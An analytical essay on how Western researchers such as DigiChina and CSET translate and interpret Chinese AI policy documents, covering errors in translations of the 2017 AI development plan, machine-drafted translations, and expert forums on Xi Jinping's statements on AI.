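Some errors are easy to spot. A list of research topics includes "rain-inspired sensing" instead of "brain-inspired sensing". The same list has "deep intensive learning" where the Chinese means deep reinforcement learning, a standard method in which a neural network learns from rewards. Sapio's team translated that term correctly. Any proofreader could have caught the first mistake, and an AI researcher who doesn't read Chinese would probably have queried the second.

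Other mistakes read smoothly in English but hide something of interest. The State Council wanted breakthroughs in graphics processors, the type of chip on which companies train most AI models. DigiChina translates this as "graphic processing", so an analyst looking for early signs of China's chip ambitions could miss it. DigiChina also uses "common AI data models" for a phrase about mathematical models of "general" AI, or 通用人工智能. That Chinese term now usually means artificial general intelligence, although the drafters may have meant something looser in 2017. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translates the phrase as "general artificial intelligence mathematical model", which is clumsy but keeps the important word, "general".

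The most serious problems are in the short section on military-civil fusion. In the Chinese text, officials are to organise basic AI research with sharing between military and civilian users as the guiding aim. DigiChina's translation omits the clause about sharing, and the sentence still reads as complete. A few lines later, an instruction to encourage strong civilian research organisations to join defence projects becomes "Encourage and advantage people's scientific research forces". The translation variously calls the policy "civil-military integration", "military-civil integration" and "military-civilian integration", but never "military-civil fusion".

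A list of agreed terms would have prevented some of this. The translators used at least five English versions of 群体智能, the combined intelligence of a group: swarm, mass, collective, group and crowd. A newcomer might take them for five lines of research. But the list would not have restored the missing clause, which someone could find only by comparing the English with the Chinese sentence by sentence.

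Public correction has a similar weakness, because the readers best able to report a mistranslation can read the original and have the least need of the English. Webster fixed only the plan's title, perhaps because everyone who cited the plan saw the title. Whether readers reported the other mistakes is unknown.

Naming the translators tells readers whose judgement they are relying on and gives the translators a reason to be careful. But a joint credit for four people doesn't identify who translated a particular line. In this case all four also wrote analysis for New America about the plan, so a misreading could have affected both the translation and the analysis.

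A second translation is also a useful check, though the two teams sometimes got the same passage wrong. The State Council asked for research to clarify the "legal subject" (法律主体) in matters of AI, meaning who, or perhaps what, should have rights and duties under the law. DigiChina translated this as "the main body of AI" and Sapio's team as "the legalities of AI". Comparing the two would have shown that something was wrong, but neither conveys the original meaning.

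### Translation companies and machine drafts

DigiChina's translators are mostly people who study the policies themselves, while CSET has professional linguists write the draft and a manager who can keep terms consistent from one document to the next. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) credits a company, Etcetera Language Group, as translator and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, as editor. It also gives the date of the translation and links to the Chinese source and an archived copy.

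Such consistency would have helped with a 2016 plan that the AIDP mentions by name. CSET translated the plan as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. DigiChina's AIDP translation mistakenly adds an "and" to the title, which makes "Internet +" and AI look like separate subjects, while Sapio's team left AI out of the title. CSET does not always make its own translation, however. Its 2019 white paper sends readers to DigiChina's AIDP translation, on the old New America site, so they encounter DigiChina's mistakes too.

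Software increasingly writes the first draft. In March 2021 the newsletter Pekingnology published passages from China's draft five-year plan. Its *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035* credits the "great help of DeepL", a translation program, and describes the newsletter writer's own role as that of a filter. He chose the passages and printed the Chinese with them so bilingual readers could check the translation.

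The AIDP translations probably drew on machine drafts too, although neither team credited any software. The foundation's version has "This paper studies" at points where the State Council is ordering research. That mistake is more likely to come from a program trained on academic abstracts than from a person translating a government plan. The two versions also share odd phrases, such as "multi-energy support complementary", and describe a "heterogeneous real-time computing engine supporting large-scale training" in almost identical sentences. One team may have borrowed from the other, but more likely both started some passages from the same machine translation and revised it to different degrees.

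Machine translation programs were poor then. The industry ministry's plan, in Triolo and Kania's translation, set a target of more than 85 per cent accuracy for Chinese–English machine translation by 2020. In 2024 a working translator whose essay was featured in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* still found AI translations of complex texts incoherent or full of errors. A year later, according to *AI’s Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers*, AI translation was almost as good as professional work for some widely used languages.

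Zhang, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese*, write that researchers have done only limited systematic assessment of LLM translations, partly because human experts take so long to judge them. The paper instead uses automated comparisons of meaning and sentiment. That may work for general quality, but it would probably not help much in deciding whether *anquan* should be "safety" or "security" in a particular line.

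Today's models would be unlikely to produce "deep intensive learning", but their fluency brings a different risk. Readers of the older drafts could at least tell from awkward English that something might be wrong, whereas a smooth paragraph gives no sign that a clause is missing. It would be sensible to use AI for checking as well, by asking a model to compare a finished translation with the Chinese and list every omission and change of term. This would give a desk as small as DigiChina's a second reading for little extra work, though a person would still have to decide what to do about each item.

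The credits on DigiChina's AIDP, industry and informatization translations list only people, but they don't show whether any of the translations began as a machine draft. Creemers's AI project deals with an earlier stage of the work, finding documents worth reading.

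## How members interpret Chinese documents together

### Four authors with one voice

In late 2017, six months after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, network members Triolo, Sacks, Webster and Creemers wrote *China’s Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, a joint guide to the growing number of rules related to the law. They devised their own way of sorting the rules into six systems, which cover online content, the ranking of networks by sensitivity, critical infrastructure, data protection, network products and the response to security incidents.

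They argued that the documents formed an "interconnected matrix" rather than a hierarchy. For example, draft regulations from July 2017 counted cloud computing companies as critical infrastructure, so the network products these companies used would need a security review by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The companies also fell under the Ministry of Public Security's older ranking system and might need a further assessment before sending data abroad.

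The four had to settle on wording they could all sign, so readers cannot tell whose judgement a given sentence reflects. They acknowledged that they did not know exactly what counted as critical infrastructure, or how the regulator and the police ministry would divide up the reviews, and they guessed that this second question was holding up the new review system. They also reported that the regulator's review office had borrowed its staff from other agencies and had informally reviewed a few foreign products. They gave no source for this, and it may have come from companies they knew. Although there were four of them, they still called Level 1 the highest of the ranking system's five levels, when it is the lowest.

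The AIDP's four translators wrote three separate analyses of the plan instead of trying to agree on what it meant. The editors later summarised these in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*. The first analysis described the plan as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". The second described it as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters, though one that showed unusual foresight about governing AI. The third described it as a detailed programme that might take China past the United States. All four translators had worked on the same translation, so their analyses probably differed because they had different ideas of what a Chinese plan was for.

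### The AIDP without the master plan

*AI Policy and China*, DigiChina's first special report, brought together 14 specialists and was published in October 2019. The editors needed articles on different subjects but did not require them to agree. Topics ranged from local politics in Beijing to technology for people with disabilities. In *A Chinese ‘AI Winter’ on the Horizon?*, Schneider relayed an investor's complaint that good data was hard to find. Costigan interviewed researchers from different fields for DigiChina's *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development* (2020).

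In DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), Laskai and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, found that Chinese developers mostly built AI with TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook. Baidu's alternative had a third to a tenth as much activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, depending on the measure. Chinese AI chips could run finished models but mostly could not train new ones. By one estimate, almost three-quarters of the AI researchers China trained ended up abroad. Senior Chinese scientists were saying much of this too. Laskai and Toner concluded that American policy might be the deciding factor, because cutting off American technology would give Chinese researchers a reason to build their own, however difficult or expensive that was.

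Karman Lucero was more worried about the bureaucracy. He wrote in DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020) that at least fifteen central agencies had helped draft the AIDP, and that Chinese agencies had a history of fighting one another. As the Party tightened its control, officials might decide that doing nothing was safest. Other contributors described city governments with their own ambitions, and companies that had special roles in the plan but had to serve as platforms for others. Together, the articles make the AIDP look less like a master plan that Beijing could simply carry out, because its success also depended on rival agencies, private companies, local officials and foreign suppliers.

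Lucero's forecast has not held up well. China circulated draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Lucero had also pointed to the lack of a national law on the safety of self-driving vehicles. But Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing for DigiChina, reported that by March 2026 robotaxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had allowed commercial services in only six. Zhang credited the speed partly to a political system that can align legislation, permits and local trials. Lucero's advice on method has lasted better. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, Lucero (2019) wrote that "plans, however ambitious, do not always reflect reality," and urged readers to watch institutions as well.

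A collection also needs many outsiders to deliver long articles at about the same time. On its page for a sequel, DigiChina lists only two articles, from February and December 2020, and promises a full PDF. A Forum is easier to organise because each contributor writes only a few hundred words.

### Eight specialists on one official summary

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping led the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in its first study session on AI since 2018. The Politburo meets in private, and the fullest public account of the session was a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Ben Murphy translated the report in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

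About ten days later, DigiChina published answers from eight specialists. Webster had asked them how to understand the importance of the event and its messages, and what the report's "carefully crafted language" suggested about the leaders' priorities. Much of the argument in DigiChina's *Forum* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

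| Contributor | Main reading | New, old or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kristy Loke, independent researcher | China expects to compete by adopting AI widely, without racing to AGI | Old: DeepSeek's success has not changed the strategy |
| Paul Triolo, Asia Society | Leaders see falling behind as an existential threat | New: American controls and the fear of a US race to AGI |
| Helen Toner, CSET | The message is strikingly consistent with earlier ones | Missing: language models, agents, AGI |
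| Johanna Costigan, Paulson Institute | Officials seem tacitly willing to accept AGI if it is useful and safe enough | New: growing Party use of the phrase "paradigm shift" |
| Scott Singer, Carnegie Endowment | Xi made his most direct statement yet on AI safety, and regulation is imminent | New: "unprecedented" risks |
| Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, Concordia AI | Xi gave existing safety policy more emphasis | New: a whole paragraph on safety. Missing: which risks he meant |
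| Kevin Neville, writer and researcher | China faces the same pressures as other governments | Old: the AIDP's goals. New: greater urgency |

The sharpest disagreement was over safety. Singer saw an "apparent shift" that made China's new AI safety institute more credible. Wagner and Zhou agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new, but traced the rest to earlier documents and doubted that the speech would speed up rule-making. Toner read the same report and found few signs that the Politburo had changed its thinking.

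Singer also thought Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from a 2024 statement by an international group of AI safety scientists. The phrase is weak evidence of the scientists' influence, since Xi had promised in 2020 to make a Chinese Covid vaccine a global public good. Loke and Neville connected the phrase with Chinese diplomacy, which seems the simpler explanation.

Webster wrote the introduction and added notes where a contributor's English differed from CSET's or where a Chinese term was hard to translate, but he didn't write a conclusion or say who had the better argument. Someone who read only Singer's entry would have expected new rules, while someone who read only Toner's would have expected little change. In a joint paper, the contributors would have had to agree on wording that covered both views.

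Later events partly support each side. In July 2026 Xi again called for AI laws, risk monitoring and emergency response systems, much the same list as fifteen months earlier. That fits Wagner and Zhou's doubts about speed. But in the same speech he referred to "loss of control" of AI, which suggests Singer was right about the direction.

The choice of panelists affected the range of answers. Wagner, Zhou and Singer all study AI safety in China, so the attention to safety is unsurprising. None of the panelists argued that AGI was central to Xi's plans. A Jamestown Foundation analysis (2025) came closer to that view, tracing general AI to the official idea of "new generation" AI in 2017 and finding that Xi's 2025 remarks gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and widespread use. Adding a contributor with that view would have made Loke's reading look less secure.

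### The Forums of 2026

Costigan and Webster edited another Forum in March 2026, on technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, and added responses after it went online. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) had nine contributors, including Costigan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

Triolo and Costigan differed over the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Triolo translated it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and reported that the drafters wanted to explore developing it as part of a much broader push to make AI the organising principle of industrial policy. Costigan translated it as "general-purpose" AI, and thought officials were treating it as a worthwhile but distant goal. The Chinese phrase allows both translations. Costigan is more persuasive about how much priority officials gave it, because the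 government's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI.

The next panel had a fuller text to work with, a speech Xi had given in public. Five specialists discussed it for DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said Xi's reference to "loss of control" was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but she was unsure whether he meant the same thing by it as international safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a modest shift in attitude as Chinese models approached the frontier.

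Two entries drew on more than the usual reading of documents. Sacks had gone to Shanghai, where she heard discussions of whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. Kendra Schaefer adapted hers from a newsletter by Trivium China, the consultancy where she works. Adapting existing work saves a small editorial team time, but some readers had already seen her argument. The Asia Society's panel on the same conference, from Graylin and colleagues, included Triolo and Loke, who had both taken part in the 2025 Forum. Few people do this work in English, so the two panels' views may not be fully independent.

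### From translations to research

DigiChina seems to be moving away from translation. Its newsletter announced only one translation between January 2023 and May 2025, of the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, and every later post introduced a forum, a report or other analysis. The newsletter is too incomplete to calculate a reliable yearly ratio of translations to analysis. But none of the six items featured on DigiChina's home page, the newest from December 2025, was a translation either, though the project still said it worked "primarily through translating and analyzing Chinese-language sources". CSET now translates many of the same kinds of documents, which probably makes it easier for DigiChina to focus on interpretation.

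The October 2025 lexicon entry on "agentic AI" is closest to the older work. In it, DigiChina distinguishes terms built on *daili* (代理), someone who acts on another's behalf, from *zhinengti* (智能体), an "intelligent entity", which emphasizes autonomy more. One Chinese government think tank used both in the same report, so an analyst who searched for only one could miss relevant passages. The entry also covers a standard that the think tank wrote with more than 20 companies. The standard's full text did not seem to be public, so DigiChina had to rely on reports about it.

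Caroline Meinhardt, a policy researcher at Stanford, and Webster had even less information for DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), which they published five days before the institute's launch event in Paris. The website of the institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was only in English and had broken links. It listed eight member institutions and ten experts but did not explain the experts' roles. Meinhardt and Webster could not find a director and guessed who the leading figures were from the list of launch speakers. They offered three possible reasons why China had been missing from an international network of such institutes, but said the real reason was unclear.

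They also wrote that the Chinese government appeared to have put the institute forward. Four months later, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published a longer Carnegie study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Its title suggests that the experts took more of the initiative. Both accounts could be true if officials approved what the experts had built, but the website alone could not have settled the matter.

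*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, moved furthest from translation. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and its co-authors include two Stanford computer scientists, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning. The report combines a comparison of four handpicked families of Chinese models with test scores, licences and data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It also draws on consultations with participants in a closed-door roundtable at Stanford.

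They found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8 per cent. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models, many with designs that made better use of scarce chips. The state had helped by training engineers, funding research and supporting computing infrastructure, but DeepSeek seemed to have succeeded with little or no direct support. So the AIDP, which had endorsed open-source development in 2017, was again one influence among several.

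Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledged that the numbers have limits. A download does not show that anyone used the model, and developers often report their own test scores. The report also warned that Beijing might restrict open releases if they came to seem dangerous. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) noted that the releases had continued despite a year and a half of such speculation.

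### What public documents leave out

Several readers can show how uncertain an interpretation is, but they cannot fill in what the document leaves out. All eight contributors in May 2025 relied on one official summary, and none could tell from it who had argued for the safety paragraph or whether anyone had objected. Wagner and Zhou thought the Politburo might have discussed the most extreme risks of AI, but rightly called this unconfirmed.

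Policy documents also don't always predict what happens next. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, pointed out in the March 2026 Forum that China's clean-energy plans tend to set targets too low. The country added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years, far more than planners had seemed to expect, so readers can't simply discount every Chinese target as too optimistic. Charles Sun of Yale, who looked at companies, found that Zhipu had adapted its models to Chinese chips before officials finalised the five-year plan, because public contracts in effect required it.

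Interviews can fill some of the gap. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes small surveys in which influential members of China's AI policy community ranked the risks that worried them most. In early 2024 they ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven, and two years later near the top. Sheehan compares the groups to focus groups, but participants did rank their worries against one another, and Politburo summaries rarely include such a ranking.
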